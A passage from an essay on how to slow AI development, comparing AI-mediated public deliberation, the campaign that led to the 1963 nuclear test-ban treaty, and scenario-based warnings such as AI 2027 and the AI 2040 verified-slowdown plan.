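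A system like this could show what kind of slowdown people would accept, which a poll can't. For example, a group might agree to a one-year pause if China joined. But a statement that everyone accepts can be vague, and critics of the Habermas Machine argue that aiming for consensus misunderstands what deliberation is for. An earlier experiment with a more modest aim, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), gave people an AI assistant that suggested how to word messages in political arguments. The conversations improved and people became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their policy positions didn't change.

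Deliberation is still hard to scale. An AI mediator can read thousands of opinions in seconds, but people have to write them, read the results and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but the public would again be following advice it hasn't examined.

### The campaign against fallout

Public pressure has helped limit a dangerous technology before. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Over the next year and a half, more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations an appeal to end nuclear tests, signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

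People could also check the danger for themselves. Fallout contains strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows' milk to children's bones. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. The first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had increased as testing continued. The survey was a simple epistemic tool that freed parents from relying on the government's assurances. On 1 November 1961, tens of thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a day to protest against the arms race.

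President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave the campaigners much of the credit for moving Kennedy towards a treaty. But the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments. The Soviet Union was falling out with China, and both superpowers hoped a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons. Tests in the air were also fairly easy to detect, as the Geneva experts had agreed in 1958.

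The treaty of August 1963 also placed few limits on the armed forces. Because it allowed underground tests, weapons development could continue, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous underground programme. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. Much of the public lost interest once the fallout was gone, and a treaty banning all tests took another 33 years to negotiate.

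AI campaigners have a harder task than the campaigners against nuclear testing did. Fallout was already in people's milk, while the worst dangers of AI are still predictions. The test-ban campaigners' main demand was simple, and governments could meet most of it without giving up their weapons. Their campaign also took more than nine years from the Pacific test to the treaty, longer than many AI researchers expect to have.

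### A warning that reached both audiences

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, reached both political leaders and the public. It describes a race to superintelligence that could end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that millions of people read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

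Vance told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. When his interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Reading a vivid account of the danger had not removed his worry about China.

In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal that tries to address that worry. Axios' *First look* describes it as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies would publish almost everything about their AI research, and each government would regulate its own companies while the other checked. If the deal collapsed, new data centres would be destroyed so that a renewed race would not be faster than the old one. Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of something like this happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it did happen,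 Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

Kokotajlo told Axios it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. A proposal that leaders ignore today could still matter if an accident or an election made them look for a plan. The public can demand that AI slow down but is unlikely to design a system for inspecting data centres.

### Where the routes meet

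Leaders can act faster than the public, but they can also change course faster. OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days, and a new president could cancel a predecessor's policy in a morning. Public opinion moves slowly and people lose interest, but it can produce laws and treaties that outlast that interest, such as the 1963 treaty, which is still in force.

It is hard to say whether advice to leaders or information for the public is easier to manipulate. Someone who corrupted a single adviser could mislead a whole government, and secrecy would make this hard to notice. Millions of people are harder to mislead if they use many different systems and can compare the answers. But if most of them use two or three popular chatbots, one change by a developer could affect many of them at once. The public would notice a bias only if researchers and journalists could test the models freely.

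Public pressure also works better in some countries than in others. American voters can punish a president who races to build AI, while Chinese citizens have far fewer ways to influence Xi Jinping. A campaign that succeeded only in democracies might slow one side of the race, the outcome many American officials fear most. The Soviet Union signed the test ban without an independent protest movement at home, but its leaders had their own reasons to want it. Slowing AI in China would probably depend more on advice to leaders than it would in the United States.

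Advising leaders and informing the public can support each other. A minister who privately accepts a warning may still need voters to forgive her for the jobs and tax revenue lost by slowing AI, and a worried public needs someone with access to unreleased models to tell it whether a particular training run is dangerous. A government could help both the minister and the public by publishing as much of its AI adviser's analysis as security allows and letting opposition parties question the same system. The minister would then find a warning harder to ignore and could more easily defend acting on it.
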